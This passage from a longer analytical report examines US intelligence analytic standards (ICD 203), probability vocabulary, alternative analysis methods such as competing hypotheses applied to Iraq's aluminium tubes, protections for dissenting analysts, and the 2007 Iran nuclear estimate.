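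Congress also specified what reviewers should look for. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018), a paper on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), quotes the list. Reviewers ask whether a report draws on all available sources, describes their quality and reliability, expresses uncertainty or confidence properly, distinguishes intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgments, and includes alternative analyses where appropriate.

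Fingar supervised the work of turning this list into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), dated 21 June 2007. James Clapper, then the director, signed its replacement, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on 2 January 2015, and it is still in force with amendments. One amendment gave the analytic ombuds, who hears complaints of bias, a more independent position. Another requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive training in the standards every year. The original 2015 text only required agencies to cover the standards in their training programmes. Congress had ordered the yearly training in December 2022, in a provision that expires after five years.

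Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources and sound in its tradecraft. Good tradecraft has nine parts:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources and methods.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate intelligence from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternatives.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including the implications.
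6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgment has changed, or that it has not.
8. Make accurate judgments.
9. Use maps, charts and other visual material where they help.

Fingar calls most of the required practices "essentially a repackaging" of older methods, and good analysts had probably followed them for decades. But analysts now have a common rule to cite. No such rule existed when the biological weapons analyst thought the claim about Iraq's arsenal should begin with "we assess that."

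He also recalls that he and a senior colleague decided to highlight the standards in the National Intelligence Council's products because he knew Congress would judge the new office by them. The Iran estimate was therefore something of a showcase for the standards, and may not be typical of ordinary intelligence analysis after 2007.

### Sources and assumptions

Under the first standard, analysts identify the sources behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality, such as the information's age and completeness, whether the source had real access to it, the source's motives, and whether an adversary might have planted it. A companion directive, ICD 206, governs how analysts cite and describe sources. It dates from January 2015 and gained a supplement in December 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list of *Intelligence Community Directives*. GovCIO Media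 & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* describes the supplement as stricter rules for citing public and commercially available information.

The most useful device is the source summary statement, a short passage that describes the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and names the most important sources. For Iraq's mobile biological facilities, an honest one might have read: "This judgment depends almost entirely on one man. No American officer controls access to him, and nobody has established whether he is reliable." A senator could have read that in ten seconds. But such statements are only "strongly encouraged" in the directive, so a drafter can omit one without breaking a rule.

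The accuracy of a source description depends on what the analyst knows about the source. In the Iraq case, nobody had withdrawn the known fabricator's reports, so an analyst who fully complied with ICD 203 could still have described him as credible. For the Iran estimate, the NIC addressed this problem by requiring the collecting agencies to vouch for their own sources.

The third standard deals with layering, the fault that the Senate Intelligence Committee found in the chemical weapons judgment. Analysts have to distinguish between intelligence, which is what the sources report, assumptions, which are what the analyst supposes in order to frame or support the argument, and judgments, which are the conclusions drawn from both. In the Iraq case, the tanker truck was the intelligence, its link to chemical weapons was the assumption, and the judgment was that Iraq had renewed production.

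When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it, explain how the judgment would change if it is wrong, and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their minds. If the 2002 estimate had followed this rule, it would have had to state that the case for new production largely failed if the truck had some ordinary use.

A rule that tells analysts to list their assumptions helps most with the ones they already half doubt, because they can only list assumptions they notice. In 2002 collectors and analysts hardly treated the existence of Iraq's weapons as an assumption, and would quite possibly have listed it as an established fact. To find assumptions like that, analysts need someone who disagrees with them.

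### Likelihood and confidence

The 2007 estimate included a page explaining its vocabulary, with words of probability arranged in order from "remote" to "almost certainly" but no numbers. The 2015 directive attached numbers to them. An analyst who expresses a likelihood has to choose a term from one of two sets:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
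| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale has no term for 0 or 100 per cent, which is sensible. But some of the bands are very wide, which matters when analysts build one judgment on another. Suppose a conclusion needs three steps, each "likely" given those before it. If each step has a 55 per cent chance, the conclusion has about a 17 per cent chance of being right. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the conclusion has about a 51 per cent chance. A reader who sees only the word "likely" at each step cannot tell whether the conclusion is "very unlikely", has a "roughly even chance" or falls somewhere in between.

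Confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, and is separate from likelihood. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. To avoid confusing the two, the 2015 text forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

The 2007 drafters did this several times. They judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran "probably would be technically capable" of producing enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. A reader could take "moderate" and "probably" as two doubts about the same thing and mark the danger down twice. Another could decide that the phrases mean the same and ignore one of them. Under the later rule the passage might have read:

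> Iran will probably become able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. We know roughly how fast Iran is installing centrifuges, but not how soon it will overcome its problems in running them.

The last sentence is a reconstruction based on the estimate's remarks elsewhere about Iran's progress and technical problems. It is also the most useful part, because only splitting the original sentence in two would satisfy the ban but tell the reader very little. Once the analysts explain their moderate confidence, an official knows what to ask for (better information on how the machines are running) and what kind of news should change the forecast.

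The rewriting also exposes a gap in the estimate. On the 2015 scale "probably" means 55 to 80 per cent, which leaves 20 to 45 per cent for other dates. The agencies called late 2009 "very unlikely", which would now mean 5 to 20 per cent. They also recognised that Iran might not reach that point until after 2015, but did not say how likely that was. Subtracting the other two ranges from 100 leaves anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent for the later date. That is a wide range for a president deciding whether an air strike could wait.

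The estimate's opening sentence would satisfy the 2015 directive's rule against mixing confidence with likelihood. It says the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its programme, but gives no likelihood. Analysts can thus easily follow the rule by leaving the probability out, and most readers will then assume that it is close to 100 per cent. The directive also does not define high, moderate or low confidence, although it defines the terms for likelihood.

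### Why the halt came first

ODNI added the duty to explain changed judgments, which was not on the list in section 1019. The 2007 version required analysts to show that their analysis was consistent over time or to highlight the changes and explain why they were made. The 2015 version is more detailed. Analysts must state whether each major judgment repeats, changes or begins the agencies' coverage of a subject, and make clear what new information or reasoning led to that judgment.

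The rule guards against unannounced changes in judgment. The agencies became much more alarmed about Iraq between their earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate, but someone who read only the estimate would have had trouble seeing that their view had changed, let alone why. An official who knows that a judgment is new can ask what is behind it, which protects against sudden alarm. In 2007 the rule also guarded against the temptation to bury a politically awkward reversal deep in the estimate.

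It made sense to put the halt first for officials who had read the 2005 assessment, because the halt was the new finding. The public had not read that assessment, so people who read about the estimate in a newspaper took its first sentence as a summary of Iran's nuclear activities, when it was a correction to an earlier document about one part of them. The exclusion of Iran's declared enrichment appeared in a footnote.

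The rule did not strictly require this order. The drafters attached a table comparing the 2005 judgments with those of 2007, which largely met the duty to highlight a change. They could have opened with something like this: "Iran will probably be able to make enough uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, as we judged in 2005. We have changed our view on one point, and now believe that Iran stopped designing the weapon itself in 2003." A reader of those two sentences would have understood both the danger and the correction. But anyone who later noticed that the agencies had put their largest reversal second might well have accused them of hiding it, and the agencies had good reason to fear that accusation two years after the inquiries into Iraq.

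The agencies also gave the public only half of what the rule requires. They announced the change but kept the new intelligence behind it secret, as they more or less had to. Only readers with security clearances could therefore weigh the reasons, and some of the others guessed that the analysts were trying to stop a war.

### Whether people read the words as intended

In 1951, Sherman Kent's board wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia should be considered a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

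A fixed scale should prevent this, but only if readers know it. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms in an online experiment with 924 people. Participants read statements containing the terms and gave the probability they thought each term expressed. With no guidance, their answers matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers printed the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the figure rose to 66 per cent. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when people moved the mouse over the word, made no substantial difference.

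The participants were not intelligence officials, who see these words every week and may do better. Still, the directive requires only the words, not the numbers beside them. An analyst can therefore comply fully and be misread by most people who have never seen the table, who may well include members of Congress. Printing the range in the sentence would be an easy improvement, since it adds only a few characters. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article written amid the cuts to ODNI's staff under Tulsi Gabbard, also criticizes the scale and calls for a simpler one.

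### Whether reviewers agree on what is good

For ICD 203 to work as a check, two reviewers who read the same report should give it similar marks. Eleven years after the first version of the directive, Marcoci and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested this. They ran two experiments with a simplified form of the rating sheet that ODNI's reviewers use. People trying out an online platform wrote the reports, which were answers to reasoning puzzles that contained all the information needed to solve them.

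In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students rated 27 reports, three students to a report. They studied the criteria for about half an hour, then marked each report from poor to excellent on seven of them and used a different scale for accuracy. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in marks comes from real differences between the reports and close to 0 when it comes from the raters. Agreement was 0.29 with all the criteria weighted equally and 0 with a scoring system that gave more weight to evidence and reasoning; anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The students' marks also correlated only weakly (0.29 with equal weights) with those of the platform's own team, whom the researchers treated as experts.

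In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on marks for a practice report. Agreement on the ten reports with three raters then rose to 0.61 with equal weights and 0.49 with the weighted system. The correlation with the experts rose to 0.61. The average gap between two raters of the same report fell from 5.4 points to 4.1, on a scale of 24.

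The results support the researchers' cautious optimism less than they appear to. For the second experiment, the researchers chose the 13 reports on which the first group had agreed least. Some of that disagreement was surely due to chance, so agreement would probably have risen on a second try without any training. The students who had practised together also rated the same report afterwards. They may have agreed because they had developed a common taste in those 45 minutes, rather than because the standards have a clear meaning that any trained reader would find. The samples were also tiny, and the 95 per cent interval around the figure of 0.61 runs from below zero to 0.89.

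After the practice session, the student raters agreed more closely about how well a report expressed uncertainty and dealt with alternatives. They still disagreed about whether it described its sources properly and whether its logic was clear, the areas where training would have mattered most for Iraq. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that no reviewer should assess a report alone. ODNI already has two reviewers mark each product and discuss their marks before a third checks them, and professional reviewers may agree much better than the students did.

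Outsiders have little means of finding out how well the agencies follow these rules. Fingar said in 2008 that data on thousands of products showed the agencies were getting better, but the researchers ask in what sense. He had chosen to send Congress one combined report, to avoid unhelpful comparisons between agencies, and gave each agency its own results in private. In 2019 Congress replaced the yearly written report with a briefing. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, signed in December 2025, abolished the briefing but requires a yearly survey of analysts about objectivity. ODNI must still carry out the reviews, and under ICD 203 it still prepares findings for Congress, but a director acting alone can amend that directive. Until December 2027 the law also entitles Congress to a yearly report on breaches of the standards reported to the agencies' ombuds officials.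 The report must give the number and themes of these breaches and list the products involved. It covers only work that somebody complained about, so it cannot show how well the agencies follow their rules in general.

### Whether good form makes analysis more accurate

The eighth standard is accuracy, but a reviewer who marks a report a few months after publication usually cannot tell whether it was right, only whether the analysts made a clear judgment. The rating sheet in the experiments had just three options for this standard (unclear, conditioned and unconditioned), so a firm but false prediction would have earned full marks.

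Marcoci and colleagues quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers as writing that the agencies had placed "a massive institutional bet" on the idea that following good process leads to accurate judgments. The bet is reasonable, since analysts who write down their assumptions ought to catch some errors. But as the WMD Commission conceded, the Iraq estimate would have been wrong even if analysts had been open about its thin basis.

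If analysts give probabilities as numbers, researchers can later compare them with what happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this for 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence. When they rated an event as likely, it happened more often than the probability they gave implied, and the gap was wider for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policy.

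This finding is encouraging, and it is the opposite of the fault in the 2002 estimate. It doesn't show that ICD 203 works, because the study did not compare analysts who followed such standards with analysts who did not. Hundreds of routine forecasts are also weak evidence of how analysts would handle the rare judgment on which a government might go to war, when the other side is hiding the answer and the analysts know what their president would like to hear.

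### Haste, and the officials who decide

Analysts apply the standards in a way "appropriate to" a product's purpose, sources, customers and "production timeline". Some flexibility is unavoidable, because nobody can write 1,500 source notes for a warning that must reach the president tonight. But a government considering an attack is often in a hurry, so the clause loosens the standards at the wrong moment. Under today's directive, analysts could have cited the Senate's deadline to justify a thinner treatment of sources in the 2002 estimate.

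The opposite danger is that analysts follow every rule and stop thinking. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, another opinion article, warns of tradecraft becoming a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". Officials can also use loosely worded standards against analysts. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency to retract or revise 19 reports after an outside advisory board had reviewed hundreds. The agency said it was removing bias. A former reviewer of the president's daily brief, writing in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, read the three reports that the CIA released and found clear judgments, cited evidence and no advocacy. Both sides appealed to the same standards but reached different conclusions, which is unsurprising given how poorly the untrained raters in London agreed. A finding of "bad tradecraft"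 therefore means little unless readers know who made it and how.

The main limit of the rules is that they cover only analytic products and the people who write them. A president, a cabinet secretary or the director's own press office can drop every qualification in a speech without violating ICD 203. O'Neill (2025), in *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama treason allegation*, accuses the director of ignoring in public the standards that her office enforces on analysts. Officials can also bypass the analysis by releasing raw reports, which come with no probability scale, alternative explanation or note that the agencies have changed their minds. According to Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, the White House declassified selected raw reports in July 2026 to support claims about election interference that the agencies' finished analysis did not support. Curlee,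 who had served on the National Security Council staff, is a critic of the administration, but officials used the same method to make the case for war in 2002.

An exchange from before the Iraq war, which Marcoci and colleagues repeat from an earlier study, suggests how little the wording can matter. The only American intelligence official who had met Curveball wrote to the CIA with doubts about him. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force answered that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say", but added that the doubts deserved a sentence or two of warning. ICD 203 would have given that warning a proper place in the text, perhaps with a confidence level, but no rule, then or now, sets how probable a threat must be before a president may attack.

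## Required alternative analysis and protection for dissent

In the 2004 reform law, Congress also required the agencies to question beliefs that nearly all their analysts shared, such as their earlier beliefs about Iraq's weapons. The agencies had to test alternatives to the favoured explanation, and some analysts were given an official to hear complaints about bias or pressure. These safeguards work only if the tests are fair and the complaints reach someone who can act on them.

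### What the rules require

In section 1017 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to make one person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". Congress did not specify which reports need an alternative, who should write it or whether readers must see it, and asked for only one progress report. The phrase "as appropriate" also means that an agency can justify never testing a judgment by saying that a test was not appropriate.

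The fourth tradecraft standard in ICD 203, analysis of alternatives, gives analysts more guidance. ODNI defines it as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses to explain past events or imagine future ones. Analysts should identify plausible alternatives, discuss matters such as their likelihood and underlying assumptions, and name signs that would make each more or less likely. The directive calls this particularly important when uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have a high impact, which is true of almost any decision about a preventive attack. Each agency head must ensure that the agency's products meet the standard.

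But the directive says only that analysts "should" do this, whereas they "must" use its terms for probability. Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would write the standards into law and change "should" to "shall". It would also require most assessments to include a separate section on how the analysts handled sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and changes of view. The bill exempts anything produced for the President's Daily Brief from including that section. The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

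### How the methods work

The simplest method is a key-assumptions check. Analysts write down their conclusion and the assumptions behind it, including unstated ones. They ask why they believe each assumption and what would make it false, then work out which ones the conclusion depends on. On Iraq, the list might have included "informants who deny the programmes are lying or ignorant". Seeing this written down might have led someone to notice that analysts would dismiss a denial even from an honest, well-informed source.

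In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns an analyst or small team to make the strongest case against the accepted view. The advocate picks that view's most vulnerable assumption, looks for gaps and possible deception in the evidence behind it, and presents the opposing case to colleagues. Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent unit for this after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973. Colleagues can learn to ignore a permanent critic, however, because they know he will object to everything.

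Members of a red team work out what an adversary would do by reasoning from what he knows, wants and fears. A red team playing Saddam Hussein in 2002 might have noticed that he had a reason to get rid of his weapons but stay vague about it, because he feared Iran as well as the United States. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, later gave much the same explanation. People also use "red team" loosely for any outsiders who attack a conclusion, and Congress seems to have used it that way in section 1017.

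Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the best-known method, analysis of competing hypotheses. He set it out in eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who disagree.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each.
3. Make a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
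4. Refine the table and drop evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is the strongest.
6. Check how far the result depends on a few items, and what follows if those are wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

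Step 5 is central to the method. People tend to collect evidence that fits the explanation they already prefer, but such evidence often fits the other explanations too.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy about 60,000 tubes of strong aluminium alloy. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them as rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside a gas centrifuge. Specialists at the Energy Department thought they were more likely to be casings for artillery rockets. The table below applies Heuer's method to evidence that the Senate Intelligence Committee and the WMD Commission later described, and its scores are a reconstruction.

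| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy is very strong | Consistent | Consistent |
| The tubes are 81 mm wide and 900 mm long, like those in a rocket Iraq already made | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The walls are 3.3 mm thick, about three times as thick as in an early aluminium rotor | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Iraq asked for very precise dimensions | Consistent | Somewhat inconsistent |
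| Iraq wanted tens of thousands of tubes | Somewhat inconsistent | Consistent |
| Iraq bought through intermediaries | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Consistent (a cover story) | Consistent |

The alloy, the intermediaries and Iraq's explanation fit both hypotheses, so the analyst drops them at step 4, which removes much of what had alarmed people. Of the four remaining items, three count against centrifuges and only the precision counts against rockets. At step 6 the analyst would therefore ask whether rocket makers ever need such precision. Army specialists told the other agencies that the material and tolerances were excessive for a rocket, but Senate investigators later learned that an American rocket used the same alloy with similar tolerances. At step 8 the analyst might watch for orders of bearings and end caps that fit the tubes, which would point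 back to centrifuges.

Heuer's table does not show how much each piece of evidence should change an analyst's confidence, but this can be calculated. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that an analyst starts out 75 per cent sure the tubes are for centrifuges because of Iraq's record, and that tubes meant for rockets would match the rocket's dimensions nine times in ten, while tubes meant for centrifuges would match them one time in twenty. The match alone should cut the analyst's confidence in centrifuges to about 14 per cent. If Iraq was twice as likely to demand such precision for centrifuges as for rockets, that demand should raise it to 25 per cent. Iraq's statement should not change it, because Iraq would have said the same in either case.

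The method might not have settled the argument in 2002, because it relies on analysts' beliefs about centrifuge engineering, which only an engineer can check. The CIA thought the tubes resembled a centrifuge design from the 1950s, so its analysts might well have marked the dimensions "consistent" in the table and reached the opposite result.

Specialist engineers at the Energy Department had been objecting since the spring of 2001. They pointed out that the tubes were roughly half as wide as the rotor Iraq had tested before the Gulf War, and that their walls were too thick. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted this judgment and added that Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested the tubes in a way that suggested another use, and had taken unusually little trouble to hide the purchase.

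The 2002 estimate did report these objections. According to its key judgments, most agencies saw Iraq's pursuit of the tubes, along with other equipment, as "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its enrichment programme. The Energy Department's view that the tubes probably were not part of the programme followed in brackets, and the State Department's view appeared in a box at the end of the key judgments. A senator who read only that section could therefore have found both dissents.

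Yet the drafters wrote of Iraq's attempts to obtain tubes "for centrifuge rotors", as if no one disputed what the tubes were for. "Most agencies" also suggests a vote, and the key judgments did not explain that the outvoted Energy Department knew the most about centrifuges. The department weakened its own dissent by agreeing, on other, thinner evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One senior intelligence official told the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to say otherwise before a war.

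The public saw even less of the dispute. Three weeks before the estimate, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The white paper said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but did not identify them. The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the war that the tubes had been for rockets. Analysts had found the right alternative, argued for it for more than a year and got it into the estimate before Congress required alternative analysis.

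### Where readers find a dissent

Under ICD 203, analysts should bring significant differences between agencies "to the attention of customers", but the directive does not prescribe where in a report to put them. The 2007 Iran estimate includes the reservation about the halt, and the reason for it, in the first key judgment. This is much better than putting them in a box several pages later, because a reader could hardly miss them.

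Even when a dissent is well placed, a president has to decide whether to believe the dissenting agency or the majority. He needs to know which of them has the relevant experts, and whether the agencies in the majority reached their view independently or simply followed the CIA. The estimate could address each point in a sentence. Without that information, a footnote may do more to protect the dissenting agency's reputation than to restrain an attack.

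### Whether the methods improve judgment

Researchers have tested competing-hypotheses analysis several times, and the results are mostly disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

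*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in the method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent with one another and averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 per cent. The two papers appear to draw on the same group of analysts, so they shouldn't count as two separate failures.

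Other tests had similar results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) reported an experiment with 24 people in which the method reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis. Whitesmith (2019) tested the version that British agencies use and found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give evidence too much weight because of when it is presented.

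*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), examined a small sample of finished reports and found that those using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and implications. The fourth standard requires this breadth, although a report can cover many possibilities and still favour the wrong one. The agencies had not systematically checked whether the techniques worked.

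Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) explain in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* why these techniques might do harm. Most of the techniques counter one bias, such as overconfidence, but some analysts already have the opposite bias. The Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study were underconfident, so a method that raised more doubts would presumably have made their forecasts worse.

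Devil's advocacy has a better record in studies of group decisions, though it matters whether the advocate believes what he is saying. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced someone playing a role. This suggests that intelligence agencies should make better use of the dissenters they already have, such as the Energy Department analysts who in 2002 disputed the claim that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for centrifuges, before they appoint a devil's advocate.

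None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a decision about war, in which analysts work for months, an adversary hides the answer and the president has made his wishes plain. A completed table may also help a reader find the weak point in an argument, which the experiments did not measure. But the evidence gives no reason to think an attack is safe just because analysts followed the required steps.

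### Team B

Alternative analysis can also make a government more alarmed. In the 1960s the agencies repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. By the mid-1970s, critics of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, thought the estimates still understated the Soviet threat. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a competing analysis. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

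The outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three panels with access to the agencies' secret material. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another studied Soviet air defences at low altitude. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and became far more famous. Its members accused the agencies of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. They concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

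The complaint about method was reasonable, since analysts often do assume that foreigners think like them. But several of the panel's own claims were flawed. Cahn (1998) notes in *Killing Détente* that the panel expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when they had around 235. The panel also found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new way to detect American submarines without using sound, yet suggested that they might already have done so. Analysts made the same mistake with Iraq a generation later, when they took a lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding.

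The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 and criticised the panel on objectives because its members came from only one side of the debate. Pipes later defended the choice, saying the exercise was supposed to make the strongest case for the other view. That is a good reason to appoint a devil's advocate, but a devil's advocate's conclusion is known in advance, so nobody should cite it as an independent finding.

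### What makes a second look independent

A reviewer who would reach the same conclusion whatever the evidence adds no information, just as Iraq's statement about the tubes added none. The first question about a second review is therefore whether it could have reached a different conclusion. Using outsiders does not guarantee this, and insiders can also manage it, as the team behind the 2007 Iran estimate did when it wrote its own annex of alternative hypotheses and then changed its main judgment after new evidence arrived.

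If an official orders a review only when he dislikes a judgment, reviews will over time push the analysis towards his view, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose an honest review overturns one judgment in five, sometimes rightly and sometimes by mistake. An official who sends back only reassuring reports will turn a fifth of them into alarming ones, while no alarming reports will become reassuring. An agency could avoid this by choosing reports for review at random, or by reviewing every judgment that might support an attack. It could also have someone with no stake in the answer choose the reviewers, and require the reviewers to write down beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

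The board that asked for Team B, now called the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, flagged the 19 CIA reports that Ratcliffe ordered the agency to retract or revise. The three that the agency released concerned women in white extremist violence, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. All three touch on causes that the president's supporters dislike, and they give no evidence that the board would have objected as readily to slanted reports that suited him. The board set out to remove bias, but the retractions could add some if, as The Contrarian warns, they teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

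### The analytic ombuds

An analyst who thinks a manager has distorted a judgment can complain to an ombuds at ODNI. Section 1020 of the 2004 law requires the director to name someone there to counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and, where appropriate, open inquiries into politicization or biased reporting. The law covers only analysts who work at ODNI itself, and the directive extends the service to those at other intelligence agencies. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, normally has to use that agency's own procedures first. He can go to ODNI's ombuds after exhausting them, or earlier if he believes they will not keep his complaint confidential.

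The CIA had had an ombudsman for politicization since the early 1990s, before the law was passed. The ombudsman told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq intelligence was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. He could listen to analysts and report what they felt, but he could not change the estimate.

His counterpart at ODNI has much the same limits. The ombuds can recommend a correction but has no stated power to order one, block a report or reinstate an analyst. Confidentiality does not cover significant misconduct or violations of law or ethics. The directive requires the ombuds to operate independently and hold no other post in the office, but the ombuds reports to the deputy director who also oversees the application of the analytic standards, and that deputy works for the director. This arrangement may work well enough when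 a middle manager has pressured an analyst, but it is weak when the complaint is about the director and weaker still when it is about the White House.

The most informative public case comes from Barry Zulauf, whose *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* draws on his time as ombuds. In January 2021 he reported to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the agencies' work on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that officials had altered or delayed analysis on Russia in ways that analysts saw as political. He also found that some China analysts had been reluctant to bring their work forward because they did not want to support administration policies they disliked. Zulauf did the job properly by finding fault on both sides. But his report came two months after the election, and a similar finding two months after an air strike would be too late to affect the decision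 to attack.

Fear of retaliation is a harder problem. Curlee describes the government dismissing intelligence officials and revoking clearances, which gives analysts good reason to keep quiet. When the committee considered the 2027 bill, Senator Ron Wyden proposed changes to the law on intelligence whistleblowers, but the committee rejected them 9 to 8.

### The amendments of December 2025

In December 2025, Congress amended section 1019 to require a yearly survey of staff across the intelligence agencies. The person or office responsible for the analytic standards runs the survey, and agency heads must encourage staff to respond as far as practicable. ODNI's ombuds already ran a survey of analysts, according to an archived page called *Objectivity*, so the amendment mainly made it harder for a director to drop the practice.

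The U.S. Congress also requires separate surveys for two years at five agencies: the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the intelligence offices of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The surveys must ask staff who produce intelligence whether they perceive bias or politicization, which kinds of report suffer most from it, and whether they took any concerns to an ombuds or similar official. The last question is the most valuable because if hundreds of analysts report bias but only a handful complained, the yearly list of disputed reports that Congress receives will badly understate the problem.

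The final law is weaker than the Senate's first version. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a bill that would have required every agency head to run a survey each year and submit it to the intelligence committees. The enacted survey provision does not require anyone to send Congress the results. Members can still ask for them, as they can for the abolished briefing on reviews of finished reports, but an agency may find it easier to refuse a request than to ignore a legal requirement.

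The amendments also changed the yearly training on ICD 203, which must now be a separate course and teach analysts how to report bias or politicization.

The CIA is not one of the five agencies, but its ombuds runs its own survey. The Atlantic obtained the unpublished results in July 2026, and Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب* summarises them. Markedly more analysts than before thought that political pressure was affecting the objectivity of assessments. Most were nevertheless satisfied with their immediate managers, who they said still protected independent analysis. If they are right, the pressure comes from higher up, where an ombuds is less able to correct it.

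## How the estimate affected the debate over striking Iran

In November 2007 President Bush received the intelligence agencies' judgment that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme four years earlier. Only weeks before, he had warned that a nuclear-armed Iran could lead to a third world war, and Vice President Dick Cheney had threatened Tehran with "serious consequences". Bush did not want this judgment, but nobody made the analysts change it, and the government announced it on 3 December. It is harder to establish whether the estimate changed what he did.

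### Why the White House published the key judgments

None of the reforms after Iraq required the government to publish the estimate, and official policy was against doing so. The Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, had directed in a memorandum of 24 October that key judgments should stay classified. The agency heads began their meeting of 27 November by deciding not to release the Iran estimate's key judgments. They then approved a text meant for senior officials who already knew about the enrichment plant at Natanz, as Treverton explains. The National Intelligence Council did not want a separate public version either, because the white paper on Iraq had done so much damage.

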